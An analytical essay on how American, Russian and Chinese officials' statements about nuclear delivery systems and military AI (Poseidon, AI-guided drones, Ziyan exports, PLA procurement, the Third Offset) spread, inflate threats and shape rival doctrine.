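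More than seven years later, Poseidon was still in testing. The War Zone's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025) reported Putin's statement that Russia had tested it successfully on 28 October 2025. He said that for the first time a submarine had launched it and its reactor had then run for a while, according to VOI's *Kremlin Confirms Trump's Nuclear Torpedo Test Doesn't Mean 'Hot-hot' Trump*. He added that nobody could intercept it. The Cyprus Mail (2025) cites Russian media reports that it is 20 metres long and weighs 100 tonnes, and notes that Putin has presented it since 2018 as a response to American missile defence.

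Putin announced the test on 29 October. Within a day, about an hour before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump posted that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis".

The order's timing and Trump's stated reason, "because of other countries testing programs", suggest that he was responding to Russia. Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, also saw the order as an apparent response to Russia's recent test of a delivery system. Trump may have been responding to Russian activities other than Poseidon. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) lists a Russian test of the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile on 21 October and nuclear launch drills the next day. Trump had already reacted to the Burevestnik test by saying Putin should end the war in Ukraine instead.

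Trump may also have had China in mind. The Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 10/30/25* (2025) carried a *New York Times* article that discussed the order in connection with Beijing and the meeting with Xi. The order also did not match Russia's tests, which were of vehicles that carry warheads. The United States already tests its own. DW's *Trump's proposed nuclear tests* (2025) explained that it was unclear whether Trump wanted explosive nuclear tests, which the United States had not carried out for 33 years.

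Russia's announcements were therefore probably one cause of the order, but the evidence is not enough to separate the effect of the Poseidon torpedo from the effects of Burevestnik and China. Putin was also reporting an actual test, so the case does not show that a boast alone would have had the same effect. Nothing suggests that Trump was reacting to Poseidon's ability to steer itself.

Putin's next step is easier to connect to Trump's words. On 5 November he told his officials to submit proposals on first steps towards preparing for nuclear weapons tests, which Trump had raised a week earlier. CSIS's *Russia’s Latest Nuclear Saber-Rattling* places this in a longer pattern of Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine, but also warns that such exchanges add to nuclear risks. In just over a week, the two presidents had moved from delivery vehicles to nuclear tests in their statements, although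 Putin had asked only for proposals.

### Russian claims about AI-guided drones

On 29 June 2026, Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, told war correspondents that the armed forces were introducing AI, including in their use of drones, according to Interfax's *Белоусов заявил о внедрении ИИ в применение дронов* (2026). Vedomosti's *Белоусов* (2026) reports that he said the drones used AI to lock on to targets automatically and to navigate. This was a fairly modest claim, because a drone can do both after a pilot has chosen the target.

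Russian state media amplified these claims. On the same day, Sputnik published a military expert's comments on Belousov's remarks under the headline *West Lags Behind Russia's Next-Gen Model of Drone Warfare* (2026). In August, RT's *Командир Балу* (2026) quoted a Russian serviceman with the call sign Balu, who said that AI drones near Lyman were identifying Ukrainian uniforms and attacking the people wearing them. Balu led the motor transport section of a drone battalion. He may well have heard about the drones from their crews, but his job gave him no special knowledge of their software.

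The battlefield evidence is more alarming than what the minister said. On 6 July, a week after he spoke, a small winged Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians with its debris. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this and several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), summarizing a *New York Times* report. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) describes the drone as having no connection to its operator when it determined its targets.

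If the investigators are right, Russia was already using an autonomous weapon, and Belousov had understated what his drones could do. He may have wanted to hide the ability or avoid blame for it, or he may have been describing the ordinary drones that most units fly. The strike is poor evidence that the technology works well, because the drone missed the petrol station. Ukraine also has reason to stress the danger, because it wants help from its allies. Investigators cannot tell from wreckage alone which functions the operator had switched on.

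Other Ukrainian evidence also supports this but doesn't establish how common such drones are. The Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* says that Russia uses drones and missiles that navigate without satellites, lock on to targets automatically and keep homing after they lose contact with the operator. Its claims about weapons that search for and choose their own targets rely on reports from Ukrainian intelligence. It also notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already navigating by comparing camera images in the 1980s. A Russian official could truthfully boast of "AI navigation" in a weapon that does little more than this.

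In September, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in using neural networks in drones. He said that the V2U and a new version of the Molniya were autonomous, and that Russian systems could recognize soldiers by their weapons. Ukrainian specialists had formed their view of Russian systems largely from captured wreckage and had relied little on Russian officials' speeches. Скубей (2026), in *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»*, an article for the Russian state outlet RT, turned Beskrestnov's warning into a boast, presenting it as an admission that Ukraine was behind and quoting Russian experts who praised their country's results.

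## Exaggerating the rival's weapons

A warning about a rival's weapons can help the rival, as when RT used a Ukrainian adviser's warning to promote Russian drones. Such a warning can also be wrong because of *threat inflation*, which means describing a rival's abilities or aims as greater than the evidence supports. Some officials who do this are lying, but many probably believe what they say.

Honest worst-case planning can look like threat inflation from outside, because both lead to large purchases. Suppose American analysts think the PLA probably has 200 autonomous drones near Taiwan but cannot rule out 1,000. The Navy can honestly buy enough interceptors for 1,000 as long as it tells Congress that 200 is more likely. An official who tells Congress that the PLA has 1,000 is inflating the threat, even if a spy later finds 1,000 drones, because the official had no good reason to state that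 figure as fact at the time.

Small adjustments can also add up. If an analyst, a colonel, a general and a cabinet secretary each raise the estimate they receive by 20% to be safe, 200 drones become about 415. Chinese secrecy makes this kind of exaggeration easier. Kania (2020) warned in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that the lack of openness in Chinese military thinking can lead American planners to make worst-case predictions.

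### Why officials exaggerate and what the rival learns

Officials seldom lose their jobs for warning of a weapon that never appears, but they might for missing a real one. Raising alarm also helps them win funding. In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and colleagues, Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they learned that other countries were doing so. Officials can also use alarm to persuade allies to avoid a rival's technology, or to justify export controls that limit what companies may sell to the rival. These motives are a reason to check officials' warnings, though the warnings may still be true.

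The rival's leaders may use an inflated claim about their weapons as a pretext for building more, telling their public that a hostile power is preparing for war. They may also conclude from the claim that the other side fears them.

If Washington overrates the PLA's drones, it may be more cautious over Taiwan, which gives Beijing a reason not to correct the mistake. But a country that overrates a threat also arms against it. Suppose the PLA has 200 drones and the United States buys enough interceptors to stop 1,000. To get some of its drones through, the PLA now needs more than 1,000, and if it builds them, it will have the large force that Washington wrongly believed it had.

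### Esper's claim about exported drones

On 5 November 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper told a conference on AI and national security that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including lethal strikes. Breaking Defense reported that he stressed the word "advertised". FlightGlobal's *DoD warns China exporting killer autonomous drones* omitted that word from its opening sentence and stated as fact that China was exporting aircraft capable of autonomous attacks. Defense One's *SecDef* (2019) kept the qualification in the article, but its headline said that China was exporting "killer robots".

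Esper did not name a product, but Kania thought he might have meant one made by Ziyan, a company in Guangdong province. Defense One pointed to Ziyan's Blowfish A3, a small helicopter drone that can carry a machine gun, and quoted the company's claim that it "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including precision strikes. The drone weighs 38 kg and can carry 15 kg of weapons, according to Air Recognition's *MAKS 2019* (2019).

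Ziyan had given a fuller account six months before Esper spoke, in Global Times' *Chinese helicopter drones capable of intelligent swarm attacks* (2019). The company said that up to ten of its drones could take off at the push of a button, avoid one another, fly to a designated target and attack together once ordered. It said an operator could also control them remotely. Army Recognition adds that the A3 can stay in formation after losing the signal from the ground.

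Most of these functions automate flying. A person seems to choose the target and order the attack, in which case the drones would not be autonomous weapons as defined above. But Ziyan said that the drones engage the target "autonomously" after the order, without explaining whether they could pick out individual vehicles or people themselves. Reporters could not determine this by looking at the drone.

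The claim about exports had somewhat better support. Air Recognition reported in 2019 that Emirati forces were deploying a military version of the A3, although Ziyan had said in May that it was still in development. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (Allen, 2019) had reported that Ziyan was negotiating to sell an earlier model, the A2, to Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Allen, who worked at the Pentagon's AI centre by the time of Esper's speech, had also made a stronger claim than Esper, that China "already exports armed autonomous platforms".

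Esper's sentence was therefore accurate, but it encouraged a conclusion that the evidence did not support. According to the transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, he also asked Congress for "predictable, adequate and timely funding", warned allies against Chinese 5G equipment and criticized companies whose technology was helping China. In the discussion afterwards, he imagined an American tank whose AI would find enemy vehicles and turn the gun towards them, leaving a person to decide whether to fire. Ziyan's drones may have divided the work between person and machine in much the same way.

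### Chaillan's "done deal" and Austin's answer to pessimism

Nicolas Chaillan resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer in 2021. That October he told the *Financial Times* that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that the matter was "already a done deal". News organizations abroad repeated the claim, including DW in *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021).

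Chaillan then wrote on LinkedIn that he had "never said we lost". He said he had meant that the United States would have no chance in 15 years unless it woke up now, according to Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021). This made his claim a conditional forecast, which is hard to reconcile with "done deal". He still said that China was already leading in AI and cyber operations.

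Chaillan had seen firsthand how the Pentagon ran software projects, and he complained that it put officers with no IT experience in charge of them. This was good evidence about the American side of the competition but weak evidence of how well the PLA was using AI. He also had reasons to raise alarm. He had resigned in protest at the pace of change, and Verdict found him listed as the founder of a cybersecurity company that sold to federal agencies.

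CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, published the same month, analysed 343 AI-related equipment contracts from more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. It found that Chinese commanders were already buying AI systems, but that AI accounted for only about 1.9% of public PLA contracts. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the race was already over, but it does not refute Chaillan, because the records leave out secret projects and his forecast was about the years 2036 to 2041.

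A Chinese analyst might reasonably have given Chaillan more weight than a serving general, since insiders seldom criticize their own side. But in the interview Chaillan mainly admitted that procurement was slow, which was far from enough to conclude that American drones would not work in a war over Taiwan.

On 4 December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told a defence forum in California that "China is not 10 feet tall", and that America would compete with confidence rather than "panic and pessimism". *The defense secretary's plan for China includes better tech, less panic* (Baldor, 2021) does not mention Chaillan, and Austin was talking about China's power in general, but his remark answered the kind of pessimism Chaillan had expressed. Austin shared part of Chaillan's diagnosis, saying that Pentagon red tape was holding companies back and that AI needed to reach American forces faster.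 He also said that Chinese military activity around Taiwan looked "a lot like rehearsing". He could therefore press for reform and take China seriously without saying that the United States had lost. His confidence is weak evidence about the balance of forces, however, because a defence secretary has reason to sound confident in public whatever the intelligence shows.

### How Washington read Chinese statements

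American officials' worries had some basis in striking statements by Chinese leaders, officers and arms makers. At the Communist Party congress in autumn 2017, Xi Jinping called on the PLA to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". *Intelligentized warfare* is the Chinese military's term for war in which AI is central. It follows mechanized warfare, which centres on machines, and informatized warfare, which centres on networks and data.

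Kania treated Xi's words as authoritative guidance, and RAND (2026) calls intelligentization one of his top priorities. This reading is sound because Xi commands the armed forces, but an order to develop something shows that a leader wants it, and often that he doesn't yet have enough of it. China had also said little about what the order meant in practice. In 2024, CSET found that the PLA had still not released official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and that definitions of the term were "purposefully vague".

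PLA theorists suggested something more frightening, that combat might one day move too fast for human minds to follow. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) takes its title from this idea. It was a forecast about war in general, though an American reader could easily take it as a Chinese plan to hand decisions to machines. Esper made a similar point when he praised AI that could sort targets "within milliseconds".

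By 2020 Kania had found "no clear evidence" that the PLA was more eager than other armed forces to remove people from decisions. She thought Chinese leaders might be less willing, because the Party insists on absolute command of the military and may not want to share it with machines. But she warned that this could change if human involvement became a liability in combat. In June 2026 Trump charged that competitors show "little regard for appropriate human oversight", which went further than her evidence, although he may have had newer intelligence.

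Translation can make a rival's weapons sound more alarming. Kania noted that Chinese military writers use the terms "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" more often than "autonomous weapons". A cruise missile with better image recognition might count as intelligentized even if an officer chose its target before launch. A translator who called it autonomous would be adding a claim the Chinese author had not made.

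In 2018 Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the Chinese arms company Norinco, predicted that "in future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting", perhaps as early as 2025. Defense One's article on Esper's speech placed this prediction right after Allen's claim about Chinese exports. Readers could easily have taken the forecast as evidence about weapons that China was already selling.

Zeng's date has passed, and people are still fighting in Ukraine. But his company, Norinco, has automated a good deal. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) described a Norinco system that sent out drones in a PLA exercise, tracked targets and drew up strike plans. According to a company video, the system did almost everything on its own except give the command to fire. The video was also advertising, so foreign analysts should treat it with the same caution as Zeng's prediction.

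Norinco has also shown a military vehicle, the P60, that runs on AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Communist Party officials promoted it as an example of China catching up with the United States, according to a Reuters review published in the Taipei Times (2025). Reuters found signs in patents and procurement records that China was working towards autonomous target recognition, but noted that the extent of deployment was a state secret.

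### What Chinese experts write about the PLA

CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* reviewed 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 to try to get past official slogans. Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics wrote these articles mainly for one another. The paper found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compared their fears to the American "missile gap" scare of the Cold War.

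In their articles, the experts often used the supposed American lead to argue that China should invest faster. Threat inflation was therefore happening in both countries, and people in each could cite the exaggerated threat as a reason to spend more. The study did not show that these articles changed Chinese budgets, and the experts may have been repeating an argument that already had official support.

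A later CSET study by Sam Bresnick covered 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 and looked most closely at the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Most experts in those 59 thought the United States was ahead. Authors from a laboratory at Tsinghua University wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thought was perhaps an overstatement.

Some of the problems they described were basic. Experts at a naval academy complained that the PLA kept some data on paper and seldom digitized it. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war in more than four decades and so had little combat data for training its systems. Exercises were a poor substitute because they lacked the scale and intensity of real fighting. Many authors also distrusted the technology itself, fearing that AI would fail in unfamiliar conditions or that officers would not understand why it had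 recommended an attack.

An American official who read these articles would find it hard to argue that China had already won. Lee's *Overtaking on the Curve?* similarly reported that most Chinese and many foreign analysts thought the PLA was far from revolutionary uses of AI. But the articles are imperfect evidence. PLA affiliates wrote only 20 of the 59, and even they may not have known about secret projects. Researchers who want funding have a reason to stress China's shortcomings, while censorship discourages them from doing so. The articles also stop at the end of 2022, before DeepSeek existed.

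### What the PLA has been asking for

Procurement records are better evidence of what the PLA is doing, because they show what it is willing to pay for. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, whose winners included 1,560 organizations. Suppliers outside the traditional defence sector won 764 contracts, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*.

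These awards are not directly comparable with the 343 contracts from 2020. The earlier figure covered equipment contracts, while CSET's definition for the newer records includes data labelling and hardware that "may" support AI. The newer records average about 1,430 awards a year, but an official who told Congress that Chinese military AI contracts had quadrupled would be exaggerating the threat, even though both numbers are accurate.

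The most alarming evidence comes from the PLA's requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a February 2026 CSET report by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, focusing on those for command, intelligence and targeting. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles (320 km). Others were for AI to track ships, identify submarines from sonar data, predict satellite orbits and produce deepfakes. Many contracts had deadlines of only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA wanted to try many ideas quickly and drop those that failed.

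These records support some of the American alarm, and they make it hard to dismiss Xi's call for intelligentization as a slogan. Probasco and colleagues concluded that Beijing was "backing up its words with concrete steps" and saw a particular interest in countering American strengths at sea and in space.

The records do not show that the PLA has the weapons American officials have warned about. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems and could not tell whether the PLA had adopted any of the products or whether they worked. They left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later papers, so the report has little information on autonomous weapons. The records also exclude classified projects, so they could understate Chinese progress as well as overstate it.

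Many of the PLA's requests were routine, such as those for number-plate readers for its bases, translation software, and forecasts of tides and fog. The word "target" could also mislead, because the Chinese phrase for "target detection" can simply mean finding an object in an image. Some bidders are also dishonest. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) describes a company that the PLA banned from bidding for a year for submitting falsified materials, an offence the article calls common.

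In March the three researchers presented their findings to a wider audience in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *China's AI Arsenal* (2026). The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarized the article and mentioned drone swarms and "autonomous decision-making systems". A reader of such a summary could easily mistake a request for a working system. In June, experts said in Euronews' *'AI is the key to global power status'* (2026) that the extent of China's military AI remained unclear.

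CSET has also used the records in the debate over export controls. The February report found that the PLA was seeking advanced American-designed chips and argued that looser controls would help it. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) took up that case in April. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Bresnick worried that Washington would use blunt measures, saying there was "momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy". The case against loosening controls does not depend on exaggerating what Chinese weapons can do, because the evidence that the PLA wants these chips is fairly direct.

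Some of the requests concern how officials' words reach a rival. The PLA asked for software to translate foreign broadcasts live, recognize leaders' voices in recordings, collect news and think-tank reports, and predict political events. Probasco and colleagues think the United States may have to find new ways to send credible signals if Beijing comes to rely on such tools. If the software works, China will miss very few American statements about AI. But the software might also give a retired official's angry interview as much weight as a presidential order unless an analyst corrects it.

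### How Beijing answers

In early March 2026, a Chinese television reporter asked the foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI-powered cyber tools with leading companies. The tools would search China's power grids and other sensitive networks for weaknesses that the United States could exploit in a conflict. The reporter quoted an unnamed person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, who had called the plan "a response to what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails".

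The spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not address the charge about guardrails. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), she called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace and said it had been attacking Chinese infrastructure since before the development of AI. She said China would protect itself "with all measures necessary". That phrase would let Beijing present its own cyber build-up as a response to Washington, just as the unnamed American had presented the Pentagon's plan as a response to China.

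Mao also said that China had expressed its "deep concern" to Washington through several channels. If so, those private messages are probably a better guide than her public reply to how worried Beijing was, given what Katagiri and Min found about private and public statements during the Berlin Crisis. Her reply committed Beijing to nothing, and it was as much about a reported American plan as about any claim concerning China. The American worry also had some basis. Probasco and colleagues cite two recent hacking campaigns, Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, as signs that China was already monitoring American telecommunications and might be able to disrupt critical infrastructure.

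On 14 September 2026, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that spreading "threat narratives" about AI served nobody's interests and would only disrupt efforts to govern it internationally. According to a Xinhua report on the PLA's news website, he was answering a question about the heads of American AI companies, not responding to a defence official. A reporter had asked about calls by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk for the industry to slow down, and added that Amodei had described a Chinese lead in AI as a risk to American national security.

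Guo's phrase does not distinguish exaggerated warnings from accurate ones, so Beijing could use it against either. The PLA's website carried his words, which shows that the military's media thought them worth repeating, but not that commanders felt threatened. No known evidence shows that the claims by Esper or Chaillan changed what the PLA bought. Neither Mao nor Guo gave details of China's military AI in these replies, although Kania had argued in 2020 that greater openness would benefit Beijing.

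## How American announcements entered Chinese military doctrine

American officials also announce plans for their own forces, and some of these plans have appeared in Chinese military writing. The best-documented case is the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon effort begun in 2014 to restore the American military lead over China and Russia. Chinese authors cited it for years, often as a reason for the PLA to adopt AI faster.

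A state that studies a rival's plans can copy the rival's methods, which is called *emulation*, or find ways to defeat them. If the US Navy announced drone swarms, the PLA could build its own swarms or buy jammers to stop the American ones. Armed forces also copy allies and methods they admire, so emulation isn't necessarily a sign of fear. Some weapons serve as both emulation and countermeasure. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Elsa Kania describes an exhibit in China's Military Museum that shows a drone swarm attacking an aircraft carrier. Such a swarm would use a method that American officials were also promoting, against a type of ship on which American power in the Pacific depends.

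### The Third Offset Strategy

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the effort on 15 November 2014 at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. He predicted that it would become "a game-changing" strategy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative*. To *offset* a rival's strength is to make up for it with a different advantage instead of matching it. The United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies in the 1950s, and on precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. Hagel wanted a third such advantage. The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military’s technological edge* (2014) listed robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and 3D printing among the technologies he hoped to use, but did not mention AI.

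AI became central over the next year and a half, mainly through speeches by Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense. The plan had been taking shape since his confirmation in that post, as FitzGerald and Brimley wrote in *Press Note* (2014). In November 2015, according to the transcript in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, he named five building blocks:

- machines that learn, for example to respond to a cyberattack faster than a person could
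- computers that help people make better decisions
- wearable electronics and other aids for soldiers
- crewed and uncrewed vehicles that fight together
- autonomous weapons

The following April, in Brussels, Deputy Secretary Work called AI and autonomy the "technological sauce" of the Third Offset Strategy and promised that humans would always make the decisions on lethal force (*Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*).

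These were mostly ideas to be tested. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, a speech given on 14 December 2015, Work (2015) told his audience to expect $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations that would show whether the five ideas were sound. The Pentagon's scientific advisers believed AI was at a turning point, but Work acknowledged they could not prove it.

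Work also set out a policy on secrecy: "We will reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage." He wanted competitors "to wonder what's behind the black curtain". Will Roper, who ran a Pentagon office that looked for new uses for existing weapons, said in Air University's *DoD Strategic Capabilities Office Is Near-Term Part of Third Offset*, "You just don't talk about your best capabilities." A Chinese analyst who believed them had to assume that the Pentagon had something better than what it showed, but could not tell whether any such weapon worked or even existed.

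Work thought the policy had succeeded before. He told his audience that a 1977 American demonstration of guided weapons, called Assault Breaker, had shaken the Soviet military so badly that it held a large exercise based on what it thought had happened. Within five years, he said, the chief of the Soviet General Staff had concluded that such weapons could stop a Soviet offensive as effectively as tactical nuclear weapons. Work was promoting a similar strategy at the time, so he had reason to describe the earlier one as a success.

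He also described a disclosure that backfired. The Pentagon revealed its work on Conventional Prompt Global Strike, a non-nuclear weapon meant to hit any target on earth within an hour, expecting this to strengthen deterrence. Russia instead saw the weapon as a way to kill its leaders in a first strike, according to The Diplomat's *Pentagon’s ‘Third Offset’ in the US ‘Rebalance to Asia’* (2016). An article in War on the Rocks describes a general trade-off in which concealing a capability delays a rival's response, while revealing it may provoke one.

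Work expected rivals to copy the Third Offset. In Breaking Defense's *We’ll Unveil Third Offset Details In FY17 Budget, Except The Black Part* (2015), he said the Pentagon was planning for an advantage of only five to ten years because there were "too many fast followers". He also thought an authoritarian state that adopted American methods would have to give its junior officers more initiative, which might eventually change its society and make war less likely.

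### What 140 Chinese articles contain

Jinghan Zeng's Lancaster University study, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, examined how Chinese specialists discussed these ideas. Zeng searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in the title and found 140, published between 1988 and 2022 and totaling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Zeng reviewed all of them and used text-analysis software to count words. Most of the writers worked at Chinese military institutes, universities and companies.

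The earliest article, from 1988, was about computer systems that help military managers make decisions. In it, Qian Xiaojiang noted rapid American progress and wrote that China should "have some sense of urgency". Few others wrote on the subject until 2015, when the number of articles began to rise.

The United States appeared in 90 of the 140 articles and was named more often than all other countries combined. Russia came next, followed by Europe (which Zeng counted as one entry), Japan, the United Kingdom, Israel, India, France, Germany and Korea. Phrases such as "the US publishes" and "the US proposes" were among the most common, which suggests the writers were following American documents and announcements as well as American weapons.

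Wang Li, the defence electronics author quoted earlier, wrote in 2017 that Washington had released the Third Offset to widen its lead, and warned that "being backward means being under the control of others". Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University had argued in 2016 that an army behind in mechanization could buy better equipment, and one behind in information technology could catch up gradually. But Hu thought an army that fell behind in intelligentization might never catch up, "because war may not give you time".

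A few authors urged caution. Li Hao and Du Yanbo (2022) criticized colleagues who built military theories on a vague understanding of AI and "maximized imagination". They thought adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA. Zeng found that such warnings were rare, but pointed out that people who write about military AI tend to be its supporters. Officers who thought the subject overrated may have written about something else.

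Zeng used only open sources and cautioned that the articles do not represent the PLA's official position. The search counted only articles with both words in their titles, so it would have excluded *How Unmanned Combat Can Change the Form of War*, a 2019 Chinese article whose Chinese title contains neither. Changes in how articles are titled could also exaggerate the rise. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of Chinese articles on military AI doubled from 50 to 100 a year, while the share with both words in the title rose from 10% to 20% because Xi Jinping had made "intelligentization" an official term. The search would show a fourfold increase, from 5 articles to 20.

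### Did the announcements change Chinese doctrine?

The claim that they did depends on four premises:

1. Chinese strategists noticed the American announcements.
2. They saw them as a threat.
3. The PLA then changed its doctrine.
4. It would not have done so, or not as soon, without the announcements.

Kania writes in a Hoover Institution essay that PLA academics tracked the Third Offset closely from the start. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, found that Chinese military authors also quoted Putin's 2017 remark to schoolchildren about AI.

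Many of the writers Zeng studied also saw a threat, since they believed the Third Offset was meant to preserve an American advantage over China and Russia. They were right about its purpose, because Work had said much the same. But many treated the United States as a model too, and their articles are weaker evidence of what Xi and his commanders feared.

The PLA's official aims changed, most visibly when Xi called for intelligentization at the 2017 party congress. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, writes that the term did not come up at that congress, but Kania quotes it from the published text of Xi's report. China's 2019 defence white paper then stated, in Dahm's translation, that there were "indications" of intelligentized warfare emerging. The PLA's goals changed more than its methods of fighting, since the official guidance that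 CSET looked for was still missing in 2024.

It is much harder to show that the PLA would not have changed course anyway, because at least four other causes were at work in the same years.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in four of five games of the ancient Chinese board game Go. In April the journal *China Military Science* summarized a workshop on the match and its lessons for military command. In August the Joint Staff Department of China's Central Military Commission cited AlphaGo in a commentary calling for AI to support commanders' decisions. Because that commentary came from the PLA's high command, it is better evidence of official thinking than any of Zeng's 140 articles. The most cited and downloaded of those articles was also about AlphaGo. Chinese officers could follow the games themselves, but they had to trust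 Work's description of much of the Third Offset.

The two causes are hard to separate. Work himself cited AlphaGo in Brussels a month after the match, and the match may have made his earlier speeches more believable. Yearly article counts cannot distinguish the effect of speeches in late 2015 from that of the match in March 2016, especially since academic articles take months to write and publish.

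In 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI and a national research plan. According to Zeng's study, many Chinese strategists took them as signs that Washington was making AI a national priority. China released its own national plan in July 2017, and some analysts noticed close similarities to the American documents. Chinese military authors did not always distinguish civilian plans from military ones. One passage that Zeng quotes as typical says the US military proposed the Third Offset in 2016 and released the national research plan. Hagel had announced the strategy in 2014, and the research plan came from a White House council. If these documents influenced Beijing, then some of the American official statements that mattered were not about weapons.

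The PLA could have concluded that it needed AI to attack enemy networks even without Hagel's and Work's statements. China had supported AI research since the late 1980s through a state technology programme called the 863 Plan, and Xi urged the PLA to innovate in August 2014, more than two months before Hagel's speech. Dahm argues that intelligentized warfare grew out of ideas the PLA had been developing since the early 2000s, when it put information at the centre of its doctrine. Its planners wanted to paralyse an enemy by breaking the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. As those networks grew more complex, the planners came to think that only AI could analyse and attack them fast enough.

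Hu Xiaofeng wrote that both AlphaGo and "Deep Green", a Pentagon research project on AI for commanders, had given Chinese specialists "a lot of inspiration". Chinese analysts could have learned about many projects like Deep Green from budgets and technical papers, even without officials' speeches. But Hagel and Work presented scattered projects as one strategy aimed at China and Russia, which probably made the projects look more threatening.

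The best evidence that American ideas shaped Chinese ones is the wording Chinese authors use. According to Dahm, they like the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), an American description of how fighters make decisions. They also wrote about flexible "ubiquitous networks" that resembled an American research concept called Mosaic Warfare, and about a kind of long-range autonomous warfare that Dahm presumes they took from a US Army concept. A computer winning at Go cannot explain these borrowings, but they came from American military thought in general, some of it much older than the Third Offset.

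The PLA would probably have turned to AI without the Third Offset. The announcements seem to have added urgency and given Chinese officers an argument to use with their superiors. Kania similarly judges that American concepts and initiatives "intensified" a modernization that was already under way.

Chinese planners were also interested in defeating the American methods. In December 2015 Work described a network in which one missile would observe an enemy fleet's defences so that the next seven could attack more effectively. He admitted that there was "a lot of skepticism" inside the Pentagon about whether it could protect such a network. The PLA was already trying to break such networks, so his description would have encouraged it to continue.

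### Did the PLA copy American exaggeration?

The count of 132 *PLA Daily* articles on military AI mentioned earlier comes from Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese army colonel. He wanted to know whether the PLA's enthusiasm for AI came from ignorance of its weaknesses, and found that it did not. Chinese authors wrote at length about weapons escaping control, biased training data, enemy deception and wars that escalate faster than politicians can follow. Some pointed out that a language model would be unreliable on military matters missing from its training data.

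They supported AI anyway because they expected it to create new kinds of war. Takagi sums up their attitude with a saying, "first-class armies design war, second-class armies respond to war." Some authors predicted that AI would first help commanders, then write whole operational plans, and finally run everything from planning to combat. In support of this, one author cited AI's high scores in the American bar exam, a biology competition and a university admissions test, and inferred that AI might soon surpass most commanders.

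Takagi compares such hopes with those of Giulio Douhet, an Italian strategist of the 1920s who believed that bombing alone could break an enemy's will. In the Second World War, defenders developed radar and better anti-aircraft guns, and in Takagi's view no country surrendered because of strategic bombing alone. But Takagi also points out that Germany developed its theory of fast armoured warfare when tanks were still primitive, and defeated a French army that had more and better tanks. Takagi therefore concludes that the PLA is taking a gamble, not that it is wrong.

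American officials did make large claims that Chinese authors could have copied. In May 2017 Work said that AI might change the very nature of war, which is a larger claim than saying it will change how armies fight. Chinese accounts also left out qualifications. Work had presented the Third Offset as a set of ideas to test, but Wang Li cited it as proof that the leading powers had already committed to an AI arms race. This is consistent with CSET's finding that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI.

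But the *PLA Daily* writers of 2023 seem to have taken much of their optimism from AlphaGo, its successor AlphaZero and ChatGPT, so American officials can't be responsible for all of it. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how the success of a company's product is enough to cause Chinese anxiety about falling behind. It is also too early to call all of this optimism exaggerated, because today's AI systems are much more capable than those the writers described.

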